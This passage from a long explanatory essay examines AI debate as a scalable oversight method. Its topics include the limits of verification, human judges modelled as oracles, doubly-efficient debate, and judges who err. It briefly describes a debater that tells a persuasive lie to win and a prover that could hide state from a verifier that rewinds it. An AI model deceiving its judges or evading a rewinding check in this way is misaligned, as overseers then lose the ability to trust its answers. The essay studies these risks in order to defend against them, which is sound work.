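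Another commenter thought the discussion was mixing two senses of "problem". Theorists believe it is hard to verify a count of the assignments that make a logical formula true, but trying every assignment would give the right count, slowly. Nobody can describe even a slow method for finding the best fridge. If somebody could write down a formula that quickly computed how good each fridge was, the problem would be in P, because a shopper could score every fridge and buy the one with the highest score.

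This correction matters for debate, which extends the problems a judge can decide from NP to PSPACE. That extension doesn't help a shopper who can't say what "best" means when choosing a fridge. It might help if the difficulty were that choosing a fridge is outside NP, as counting satisfying assignments probably is.

### Conditions for easy verification

AI developers care which tasks people can check because they can train a system on any task whose results they can score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's examples of tasks that are much easier to verify than to do include Sudoku and building a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. The council's main question meets none of the five conditions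 Wei lists for a task to be easy to verify, although its arithmetic meets nearly all of them.

| Condition | Does the revenue table add up? | Should the city adopt the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | No, the councillors want different things |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes, with a spreadsheet | No, the effects take years to appear |
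| Scalable: people can check many solutions at once | Yes | No, the city can try only one scheme at a time |
| Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks quality | Yes | No, fuel prices and the economy also change traffic |
| Continuous reward: a checker can rank many solutions | Partly, by the size of the error | Only if the council first agrees on a measure |

A good traffic simulator would help with speed, scale and noise, though somebody would have to establish that it was right. It wouldn't help with objective truth. Even the Instagram example meets that condition only on a narrow reading, because people agree about whether the site loads their photographs but not about whether it is good for teenagers.

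Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. The council could do this by agreeing on a target before it asks for advice. But writing a specification can be most of the job. In Wentworth's example, a customer outsources part of an app and gets back a large amount of code. Formal verification tools can prove that code meets a specification, but stating exactly what the customer wants can take as much work as writing the code. Although AI systems can now do much of the proving, a proof doesn't show that the specification is what the customer wanted.

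### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Researchers were discussing missing specifications long before anyone proposed debate. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, listed the features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it, which is very close to what NP requires of a checker. He also required a way to represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, all the legal moves, and all the knowledge the solver might acquire. If the problem involved acting on the world, the representation had to reflect the laws of nature accurately. Finally, all of this had to take only a practical amount of computation.

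Few problems count as well structured. Simon argued that even chess is less well structured than it looks, because players can't search far enough ahead to judge most moves by whether they lead to checkmate. But he thought ill-structured problems could still be analysed. An architect designing a house starts with vague wishes, then works on the floor plan, the heating and the roof, each of which soon becomes fairly well structured. Most of the effort goes into giving the problem structure. The architect may lose track of how the parts affect each other, so that a later decision undoes an earlier one.

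Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were more pessimistic in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called the problems of public policy "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. Of the ten properties they listed, four are enough to prevent anyone from reading a wicked problem as a decision problem:

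- It has no definitive formulation, so there is no fixed input.
- Its solutions are good or bad, not true or false, so no answer is correct in advance.
- It has no immediate or ultimate test, because the consequences of a policy keep arriving for years, so there is no checker.
- It is essentially unique, so there is no family of instances for a general method to cover.

Other properties on the list, such as the planner having only one attempt and no right to be wrong, concern the consequences of mistakes. A game of Hex played once for a fortune would have both properties and still have a correct answer.

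Rittel and Webber also argued that the way people explain a problem determines which solutions they consider, which is a reason to doubt that splitting a wicked problem into parts will tame it. A council that blames congestion on underpriced roads would consider charges, while one that blames poor bus services or homes built too far from jobs would look elsewhere. An AI system that divides "Should we adopt the charge?" into twelve precise sub-questions has already chosen an explanation, and a judge who checks all twelve answers may never examine that choice. A debater could challenge the division, but then the judge would have to settle a question as open as the original.

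Some alignment researchers expect better theory to reduce the number of questions that have no agreed specification. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argued that even in physics, evaluation is easy only where researchers have a robust mathematical formulation of what they are studying, and that alignment has no such formulations yet. Another replied that people can recognise a robust formulation in mathematics or physics much more easily than they can produce one. This is encouraging for questions about how AI systems work, but less relevant to the councillors, who would still disagree about drivers and buses even if they had a perfect theory of traffic.

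### Costly answers, vague standards and choices

A question can lack a usable specification for three reasons. It may have a correct answer that takes too much work to find. Its standard may be clear in most cases but unclear in borderline ones, as with whether someone is "tall". Or it may have no correct answer until people deliberate and decide what they want.

Researchers who try to build on the debate theorem have to decide which of these questions to take on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting) for a debate-trained system that an AI company uses for its own research. The version that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted online limits the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development,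 and excludes questions that involve value judgements. A typical task would take a person 5 to 15 days.

This restriction is necessary because the safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers and aims to limit how often the system gives wrong ones. An error rate is meaningless for a question without a correct answer. But even with value judgements excluded, some of the remaining questions are vague. Before the company uses a paper the system has written, further debates have to settle questions such as whether it contains untrue claims and whether it is "informative relative to the original question". Two careful researchers could disagree about the second question without either being mistaken.

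The scope also excludes much of what people most want to ask. One commenter on the post expected the most important questions to be about how a decision, such as releasing the next AI system, would affect the world, and whether those effects would be good or bad. The question about effects has a correct answer, though it may be infeasible to compute, and whether the effects are good or bad is a value judgement.

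Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the philosophical side of alignment, worried that debates would push judges into questions they had never considered, where they could rely only on philosophy. Philosophy is slow, and Dai pointed to formal theories of rational choice and of prediction that seemed good at first but turned out to be flawed. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the safety case and the original debate proposal, compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but reliable over a wide range. He argued that people can still use a theory if they know roughly where it stops working and the debaters can show when a question falls outside that range. Dai replied that nobody can formally describe the range in which the philosophical theories are right. Irving accepted that his approach would not give people access to everything the AI systems knew, and that it would fail if only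 perfect answers were good enough.

Another commenter distinguished questions whose true answers are hard to compute from questions that have no true answer, and put ethics and much of decision theory, the study of rational choice, in the second group. On that view, failing to answer them isn't a flaw in debate. Dai, however, had written of people accepting "wrong" philosophical ideas and being hard to talk out of them, which makes sense only if philosophical questions can have correct answers. So people can disagree about whether a question has a correct answer, and someone would have to settle that disagreement before applying a rule that excludes value judgements.

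### Answers only on clear cases

Vague standards are the easiest of the three to fit into a formal model. Complexity theorists already study promise problems, which have specified sets of "yes" and "no" inputs. An algorithm has to be right on those inputs and may do anything on the others. For the pile of sand, "yes" could mean at least 12 inches and "no" at most 3. For the council, "yes" could mean that traffic would fall by at least 15 per cent and "no" by less than 5 per cent.

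The debate theorem extends to promise problems with little extra work. Suppose a program with polynomial memory gives the right answer on every clear input. It can also be made to give some answer on each borderline input, and all its answers together define an ordinary decision problem in PSPACE, to which the theorem applies. But the judge can't tell from the verdict whether the case was clear. If traffic would fall by 9 per cent, the debate still has a winner, and the council sees the same "yes" or "no" as in a clear case. Allowing "unclear" as a third answer would help, but the council would then need to say where "unclear" begins, and that border can be as vague as the old one.

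Some protocols let the system withhold an answer. In the one UK AISI had in mind, the debate gives no answer when small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims could reverse the conclusion. This tests how fragile the reasoning is, but a vague question can still get a stable answer if all the judges happen to choose the same cutoff.

Asking for a clearer case, such as a taller pile of sand when it is unclear whether a pile counts as a heap, works when the person asking can reject everything else. A council could demand a scheme whose benefits are beyond reasonable dispute, but if no such scheme exists, it still has to choose among the borderline options, including keeping the present arrangements.

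The theorems were made for questions that are hard to answer because they require a lot of computation, but real questions are often hard because the evidence is hard to get. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. When it fails, a worker may have no idea whether their own part was to blame, and finding out would be a large and expensive project. Two debaters with unlimited computing power couldn't settle the question if the records don't contain the answer. A formal model can cover what the existing records support, but a theorem about that model doesn't cover the gap between what the records support and what actually happened.

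Questions that people have to settle by deliberation fit a formal model only if someone turns them into other questions. One way is to define the correct answer as whatever a chosen group of people would say. Another is to make the values part of the input. Each councillor could state how much an hour of a commuter's time is worth compared with a pound of bus revenue, and the debaters could argue about which option scores best on those figures. Two councillors who gave different figures might then get opposite answers, both correct. But this requires councillors to put numbers on their trade-offs, which Wentworth couldn't do when choosing a fridge. If a councillor guesses, the answer will be correct for the guessed figures but may not reflect what the councillor values.

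## Human judgement modelled as an oracle

Theorists who defend debate start by defining the correct answer to a question as whatever certain people would say. They leave the vague parts of a question to a person, treat that person as an oracle, and prove theorems about everything else, so they don't need to explain how the person decides. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as common to all earlier theory of debate. That is nearly right, but the judge in the original 2018 proposal was an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm.

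An oracle machine is a program that can ask a question and receive the answer in a single step, however long the answer would take to work out. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, each question is a string of l symbols and each answer is yes or no. Theorists write Mᴼ(x) for the output of a program M on input x when the oracle O answers its questions. M can be a set of plain-English instructions for an AI system. O stands for human judgement and any other source that M can consult but not inspect, such as a search engine or a camera.

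This model is meant to repair the argument's first two premises, that real questions have correct answers and that a person can stand in for the polynomial-time judge. Once M, O and x are fixed, Mᴼ(x) has a definite value, even if nobody could state the rule behind the oracle's answers. The person now only has to answer one question at a time, rather than carry out an algorithm.

### A literature review on caffeine

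Suppose a researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, to find out whether caffeine improves learning in college students. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving) treats the plan as the program M and the scientific literature as its input. Some instructions in the plan are mechanical, and others call the oracle.

| Instruction | What settles it |
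|---|---|
| Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students | A search engine, which counts as part of the oracle |
| Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws | Human judgement, with one question for each study |
| Keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks | Mostly mechanical, since the paper states its design and length |
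| Pool the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies | Mechanical |
| Use meta-regression to find features of the studies that explain differences in their results | Mechanical, once the plan lists the features |

The line between the two isn't always clear. The third instruction looks mechanical, but it can require judgement if a course ended with a large project instead of an exam. The model allows for this because the program can make one more query to the oracle.

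If the search finds 400 studies, an AI system could follow the plan by predicting, for each one, whether an expert would see a clear flaw. It may have been trained on enough text about research methods to predict well, but the researcher couldn't be sure without asking an expert the same 400 questions. A developer training the system would need those 400 judgements to score a single review.

In a harder version, the researcher only asks the question, and the system has to produce the plan and justify each step. The plan and its justification then serve as a certificate, as in NP. The program M becomes "check that every step of the plan is clearly correct, then carry it out", which requires many more calls to the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say problems of this form are arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a course of action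 and argues at length that it will work, as in the forty pages on the congestion charge.

### Checking one step

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call doubly-efficient debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a complete transcript of the program's run, including a predicted answer wherever the program puts a question to the oracle.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, either because it doesn't follow the instructions or because Alice has mispredicted the oracle.
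3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and puts at most one question to the oracle. If the step is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice's review of 400 studies concludes that caffeine helps, but only because she excluded study 57 for a flaw it doesn't have. Bob points to that exclusion. An expert reads study 57, but none of the other 399, and sees no clear flaw, so Bob wins.

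This works because if every entry in a transcript is right given the entries it depends on, the final answer is right too. So a transcript with a false final answer must contain at least one entry that is wrong given the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by running the program himself and comparing the two runs line by line. He has to choose carefully among the differences, because Alice may have calculated the pooled result correctly from her faulty list of studies. If Alice's transcript is accurate, every entry passes, and she wins whatever Bob points to.

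If the program takes T steps, up to T of them could be questions for a person. The protocol replaces those T human judgements with at most one. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. The extra factor of log T, which is about 20 for a million steps, covers keeping track of the program's place in memory. The dishonest debater will lose even with unlimited computing power. The protocol is "doubly" efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

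The judge saves this much effort only by skipping most of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol in which the judge reads the whole debate. This protocol uses the halving method from the prime-counting example, and the judge must read roughly log T snapshots of the program's entire memory.

Looking for one bad step matters most when one step can do great harm. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few phrases in them gave him enormous personal power, and the legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice. A lawyer who checked ten random sentences would probably have missed those phrases too, but an equally skilled opponent reading the draft would have found them quickly.

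The guarantee requires a transcript whose steps a person could judge, and an AI system's reasoning could become impractically long when translated into such steps. It also requires the debaters to know how the oracle would answer. In the model they can consult it as often as they like, but in practice they would have to predict people's answers, and a person would spend time only on the judge's question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect prediction may be too much to assume, and leave open whether approximate prediction would be enough.

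After training, the debate would run with no human judge, and the user would trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw. The user would then depend entirely on how well training had taught Bob to object.

### When the oracle's answers vary

Two experts can read study 57 and disagree about whether its flaws are clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a second protocol, for an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Alice now has to state that probability at each step. She might say that three-quarters of experts would call study 57 clearly flawed.

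The review can't continue without a definite answer, and neither debater should be able to choose it. Each debater therefore picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the answer is "yes" if the result is at most 0.75, Alice's probability. The result is random as long as one of them picks at random. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he can stop the debate at that step. The judge then asks many raters the question, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 0.75.

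Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose a plan asks 100 questions and reaches a positive verdict only if every answer is "yes". If each answer is "yes" with probability 99.9 per cent, the verdict is positive about 90 per cent of the time. If each probability drops to 99 per cent, the verdict is positive only about 37 per cent of the time. Errors this small can therefore reverse the likely verdict, even though Bob could hardly prove that any single probability was wrong.

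The theorem excludes such plans by requiring a plan to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if each of the oracle's probabilities shifts by at most δ, the probability of a positive verdict shifts by less than K × δ. The plan with 100 questions needs a K of at least 60. A plan that picks one study at random and reports the raters' verdict on it needs a K of only about 1. If K is small, slight errors in Alice's probabilities can't change the chance of a positive verdict by much, even if she makes one at every step.

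The judge needs a number of answers proportional to K². Every program meets the condition for some K proportional to T, but then the judge would need about T² answers, more than checking everything would take. The protocol saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

Even then, the number of answers the judge collects can be enormous. When K is 1, the judge in the published proof has to detect errors of about one part in 600 in Alice's figure, and collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The number is constant because it doesn't grow with T. A sharper analysis might reduce it a great deal, but nobody could use the protocol with human raters as it stands.

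### Why one prover is not enough

In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier questions one powerful, untrusted prover, choosing some of the questions at random. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs. By 1990, theorists had shown that IP = PSPACE, which means that one prover is enough for any problem in PSPACE. Training two AI systems to argue may therefore seem pointless.

Debate uses a second debater because the theorem about one prover, IP = PSPACE, fails when the computation includes a black box, or oracle. The debate theorem relativises, meaning that it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle.

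The proof for one prover turns logic into arithmetic by writing true as 1 and false as 0, and replacing "x or y" with x + y − xy, which gives the right value in all four cases. Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true in all four cases, when it is true in only three. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The correct formula is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, for a total of 3. To reach 4, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1.

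The verifier now picks a random value for x, say 57, and does all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The true formula gives 58 and the false one gives 14. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so the false formula had at most a 1 in 101 chance of matching the true one at the random value. The verifier does the same with y, using a random value of, say, 20. Finally, it calculates x + y − xy for x = 57 and y = 20, which gives 48, and compares this with the value the prover's formulas imply. The full proof for PSPACE also needs a way to keep the formulas simple as the problem grows.

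A black box causes trouble at this last step. Suppose x means "the study was randomised", y means "the students knew whether they had been given caffeine", and an expert's verdict on whether the study is clearly flawed replaces "x or y". The expert can give a verdict for each of the four combinations of true and false, but the verifier needs a verdict for x = 57 and y = 20, which has no meaning. The verifier could collect all four verdicts and fit a formula to them, but with a hundred facts it would need to collect about 10³⁰.

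Fortnow confirmed in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that this is the step that matters. If the oracle also answers these extra numerical questions, consistently with its ordinary answers, IP equals PSPACE again.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle (with probability 1 if the oracle's answers are random). The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of questions. If there are a million questions, changing any one answer switches the number of yeses between odd and even, but a verifier who has asked only a few hundred will almost certainly not have asked that one. A prover who could convince the verifier when the number was odd could therefore do nearly as well when it was even.

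Two debaters can settle the same problem with one call to the oracle. Alice says the number is odd, and then says whether it is odd or even in each half of the list. If her overall claim is false, at least one of her claims about the halves is false, and Bob picks a half where her claim is false. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single question, which the judge asks the oracle.

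The debate theorem still holds for a similar reason. In the three-variable game, Alice and Bob chose only between true and false, and the judge tested the formula on those values. If the formula includes an expert's verdict, the judge can ask the expert an ordinary question.

Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani gave a different explanation for why the proof about one prover fails with an oracle, attributing the failure to local checkability, the property that a computation can be checked in small pieces. Fortnow disagreed and debated the matter with Impagliazzo, as he recalls in *The Great Oracle Debate of 1993* (2009). His paper shows that local checkability still holds with an oracle if the checker can point to a long question instead of copying it out. Doubly-efficient debate relies on local checkability, since Bob picks one small piece of a computation and the judge checks it.

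*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that UK AISI's alignment team thinks an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. Irving, who works at UK AISI, treats this as a rule of thumb for cases where the judge is a person. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write out their judgement as a formula. The rule might not apply if the judge were a program that everyone could inspect.

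Irving considers relativising necessary but not sufficient. The 2018 theorem, for instance, relativises but still assumes debaters that nobody could build. A shared oracle also represents only what people can judge. An AI system may have learned to recognise good answers in ways that no person could follow, and the model leaves this out.

Brown-Cohen and Irving try to model the debaters' own intuition by adding a second oracle. It can answer every question the human oracle can and some that the human oracle can't, and it can also reply "I don't know". In the extended model, natural protocols fail on arguments that both debaters know to be false but in which neither can find the error.

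### Conclusions that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which argues for the truth. People who can't trust any AI system may not be able to count on this. A single prover can't handle every computation that uses an oracle, but the odd-or-even problem is an extreme case, because changing any one of the oracle's answers changes the result. Chen and colleagues argue that a conclusion based on human judgement shouldn't depend so heavily on each answer, since people make mistakes. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

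For robust computations, one prover is enough even when the oracle is a black box. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the prover fills in all the oracle's answers and proves that the conclusion follows from them. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers. Suppose the caffeine review would reach the same conclusion after any 20 changes to its 400 verdicts. If the prover's conclusion is false, more than 5 per cent of the verdicts it supplied must be false, and 60 random checks would find at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time.

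The prover might adapt its later answers to the verifier's earlier questions. Guan and colleagues prevent this by restoring the prover, an AI system, to a saved state before each question, so it can't know what else the verifier has asked. The method fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. In a test with an image classifier as the oracle, their verifier made a median of about 76 queries, while computing the largest result directly would have taken 67 million.

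Random checking takes sixty expert judgements instead of one, but it doesn't depend on a capable and honest opponent. Random checks are of little use, though, for a law in which a few phrases can hand someone great power. People would still need Bob to find those phrases, and the result would then depend on a single human answer, which could be mistaken.

### What the judge has to read

A person may still have to read a lot to answer one question. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and four others count how many bits the judge must read from the debate and the original input. They show that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of free advice for each input length.

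The upper bound comes from a version of the three-step protocol. Suppose a circuit of s simple operations, each with two inputs, can compute the answer. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the number of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes about log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the operation's two inputs and its claimed result. For a million operations, the total is about 23 bits. For the lower bound, a judge who reads q bits can reach at most 2^q different positions, even when each choice of position depends on the bits already read. So if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, q must be at least log₂ n.

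The paper gives a figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, which is roughly right when the circuit is about as large as the input. If checking the debate takes n³ operations, the same method needs about 63 bits, which is still very few. But most of those bits only specify where the judge should look. The count also excludes the length of the transcript and the debaters' work, which can be unlimited.

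In this result, the judge applies a fixed logical rule, and there is no oracle. The paper lists the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem. Reading three bits to check a logical operation is much easier than deciding whether a study is clearly flawed.

An older result shows why the two kinds of work differ. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, found that two debaters can decide everything in PSPACE with any oracle if the judge can read the whole debate. With a random oracle, this fails if the judge can read only some fixed power of n bits, such as n². Their counterexample uses questions to the oracle that are too long for the judge to read within this limit. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this, because the judge's reading time grows with the length of the question,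 so the expert can skip 399 studies but still has to read study 57.

### What "correct" means

In this model, the correct answer is the one the program would reach if the oracle answered every question put to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that, for a contract written by an AI system, "correctness is defined by human judgement". *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the aim as giving AI systems the same incentives in training that they would have if unlimited human judgement were available.

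A plan's correct output can differ from the truth. Suppose caffeine doesn't help students, but journals have mainly published studies in which it seemed to, and the experts see no clear flaws in those studies. The correct output of the caffeine plan is that caffeine helps. If Alice follows the plan and predicts the experts accurately, Bob will lose, even if he knows that caffeine doesn't help. He could win by attacking the plan itself, but only in the version where the judge has to check the plan, and only if the experts would agree with him.

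The city council can use the same method, but it has to decide how much to leave to the oracle. It could simply ask a person whether to adopt the congestion charge. The program would then have one step, and a debate about its transcript would end with the judge answering the original question unaided. The theorems save effort only if someone can divide the decision into many smaller questions that a person could answer. This may be possible for the revenue forecast, where an expert could judge each assumption separately.

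Dividing the question into smaller ones won't remove the choice between emptier roads and protecting people who have no bus service. The program can query the oracle for that choice, and the answer will then be correct relative to the judgement of the councillor or councillors the oracle represents.

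## Judges who err, waver or disagree

Theorists who use an oracle define the correct answer as whatever the oracle returns, so it can't make a mistake. But the expert who reads study 57 could misjudge it. If the students who received caffeine already had higher marks before the experiment, the study may be badly flawed whether or not the expert notices.

Irving wants a guarantee that allows for such mistakes. In the oracle model, this means that the output of the program M should be safe when the oracle is a group of real people. M must then query enough people to correct for random errors, and use different questions to avoid systematic ones. Irving concedes that this is a demanding requirement.

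### Errors that more judges can't fix

Random errors differ from one judge to the next, so if a tired expert misreads a table, a second expert will probably read it correctly. Systematic errors have a cause that judges share. If nobody in the field knows that a popular memory test is unreliable, every expert will approve the studies that use it.

The table compares three panels of 101 judges who vote on yes-or-no questions. In each panel, a judge working alone is right 60 per cent of the time on average.

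| How the judges err | One judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 60% chance of being right on every question | 60% | 98% |
| Independently, with a 70% chance on three-quarters of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest | 60% | 75% |
| Through one shared bias, so that all of them are wrong on the same questions | 60% | 60% |

In the last panel, the extra hundred judges add nothing. The middle panel is probably more realistic. Its majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, where a single judge would be right 30 per cent of the time. Adding more judges to this panel could not raise its overall accuracy above 75 per cent.

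Chen and colleagues suggest making a conclusion robust to a few wrong answers by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. This should work for random errors and for errors that come from a particular wording, but not for a false belief that all the judges hold. A robust conclusion still gives some protection against systematic errors if they are rare. If a caffeine review's conclusion would stay the same after any 20 changes to the experts' verdicts, then 20 mistakes can't change it, even if they all have the same cause. The guarantee no longer applies if the unreliable memory test appears in 60 of the studies.

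UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. It leaves open whether pooling judges' answers, giving more weight to confident judges or letting judges talk to each other first would help. Weighting by confidence helps if people are less sure when they are wrong, but people who share a misconception are often just as sure. Discussion could let the one expert who knows about the memory test warn the others, but it could also spread one person's mistake to the whole panel.

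Bowkis and colleagues consider more direct ways to improve judgement, such as training the judges, having AI systems point out the important decisions in their work, and using the Delphi method, a form of structured deliberation among experts. They expect these to be insufficient because human judgement has more basic limits.

A shared bias can also decide who wins a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that debate works only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, helps whichever debater argues for the judge's existing opinion. If most councillors already dislike the congestion charge, the debater who opposes it starts with an advantage.

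### Mistakes in carrying out a check

Even when a question has a clear answer, the person checking it can make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who reviews an AI system's claim through a series of small checks and may get any of them wrong. Their main example is a conference organiser checking whether a schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must satisfy, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, then draws requirements at random and checks them against the records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails.

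Suppose there are 100 requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly 90 per cent of the time. A schedule with a single conflict could have up to a 99.1 per cent chance of passing each check. The organiser would have to require more than 300 passes in a row to reduce the risk of accepting it to 5 per cent. A good schedule would have to pass all of these checks too, and if every error made it fail, its chance of passing 300 would be less than one in a trillion.

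Small checks do better when each one covers more of the claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A person can redo the whole multiplication or use a quick randomised test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. They assume the person does the full multiplication correctly about 94 per cent of the time, so a wrong product could get through about 6 per cent of the time. Five quick tests, each done correctly about 99 per cent of the time, reduce that to about 3 per cent and still accept a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. Splitting the work helps here because each part is so much easier that the gain outweighs the extra chances to make a mistake.

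These guarantees require a minimum success rate that holds whatever the AI system does, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate is not evidence of one. An organiser who is right 90 per cent of the time on average might be right only half the time when the records arrive in a confusing order. A system defending a bad schedule could present them in that order. Zhang and colleagues also exclude contested judgements from their framework.

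### Debaters who gamble

The judge in the 2018 theorem is deterministic, so the same debate always gets the same verdict. Irving has acknowledged that this model can't represent one way a debater might exploit a real person. Suppose Bob expects his honest arguments to win only 20 per cent of the time, but a bold lie would persuade the judge 30 per cent of the time. Bob then has a better chance of winning if he lies. The model excludes this gamble because a deterministic judge either always believes the lie or never does.

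Irving thought that contests among more than two AI systems might discourage such gambles. But he saw that the polynomial-time model couldn't show whether they would, since "there is no variance when trying to convince a deterministic algorithm". He called for a more precise theory for determining which training schemes hold up better against human error. He still considered complexity classes useful for comparing schemes, because a scheme that reaches a higher class should give unreliable human judges more help in noticing problems, other things being equal.

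The later oracle model, in which answers vary, covers part of this. If a lie persuades 30 per cent of people, a large panel will almost always vote against it, and Bob has nothing to gain by gambling. But if he finds a lie that persuades 60 per cent, the same panel will almost always vote for it.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In 2025, Irving proposed a version of debate that tolerates systematic errors if they are rare enough. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob first chooses a rule that marks some of the questions a person might be asked, up to a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever a person answers a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

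If the assumption is true, Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. Alice then effectively faces a judge who makes no mistakes, so a false claim loses if the original protocol works with such a judge. But Bob can also mark questions that people get right and supply false answers. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Protecting against human error in this way therefore means that true claims without such an argument also lose.

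Bob's rule has to cover every question anyone might ask, so it is far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and ask Cliff whether to overrule the person on each question. Cliff starts from the same saved state each time, which keeps his answers consistent, and a random sample of questions shows whether he overrules people too often.

This requires Cliff to work out a great deal before the debate starts. Irving suggested that Bob might build the rule during the debate, but did not know how, since people can be asked the same questions in different branches of an argument. He was also less sure what the protocol would achieve with debaters of limited ability, who could allow only for patterns of error they can describe efficiently.

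A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when, for many important questions, there are no true answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that a larger or more expert team with more time can sometimes produce better answers, and researchers can compare ordinary judgements with those. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It gives only as much protection against error as useful work allows, which may be less than people's actual error rate requires.

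### Questions people are rarely asked

The fraction ε also depends on which questions one counts. People may be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could steer most debates toward those questions. Irving therefore separates the natural distribution of questions people normally receive from the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters end up putting to them. Researchers can observe the induced distribution directly in the debates, but they may not know the natural one. They still have to assume an error rate for whichever distribution they use.

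Measuring errors over a broad natural distribution also gives Bob too much power. A commenter illustrated this with an oracle that decides whether computer programs halt. If the debate is about one program and ε is measured as a fraction of all programs, Bob can overrule every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny share of the total. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the result herself. Similarly, all 400 questions in the caffeine review could fit within 1 per cent of the questions that experts on research methods receive in a year, which would let Bob overrule every verdict in the review.

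Irving described a related approach when discussing UK AISI's safety case for debate. The idea is to assume that people are usually right about questions as they naturally arise, and to look for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate leads to questions that are too different from those. Limiting this difference could keep errors rare. For example, if people are wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary questions, and no question is more than five times as common in debates as in ordinary life, they will be wrong on at most 5 per cent of the questions in debates. The calculation gives no such limit for questions that people almost never meet outside a debate.

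A council might be good at judging whether a bus route is overcrowded and bad at judging how a road charge would change where people choose to live over 20 years. If a debate about the charge depended on the second judgement, the protocol should report that it can't give the council a reliable answer. Irving accepted that the approach would fail to compete with less cautious ones if important questions often led to judgements that people make badly and the debaters had no way to return to ones that people make well.

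He also suggested a way to extend the protocol beyond the questions people judge well. People could check a formal specification while they can still judge the questions well, and the protocol could then use code and proofs in place of some of the harder human judgements. The council could test a traffic model against past years and let the debaters use its forecasts, but the councillors would still have to judge what is fair to drivers who have no bus service.

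### Sub-questions that stay fuzzy

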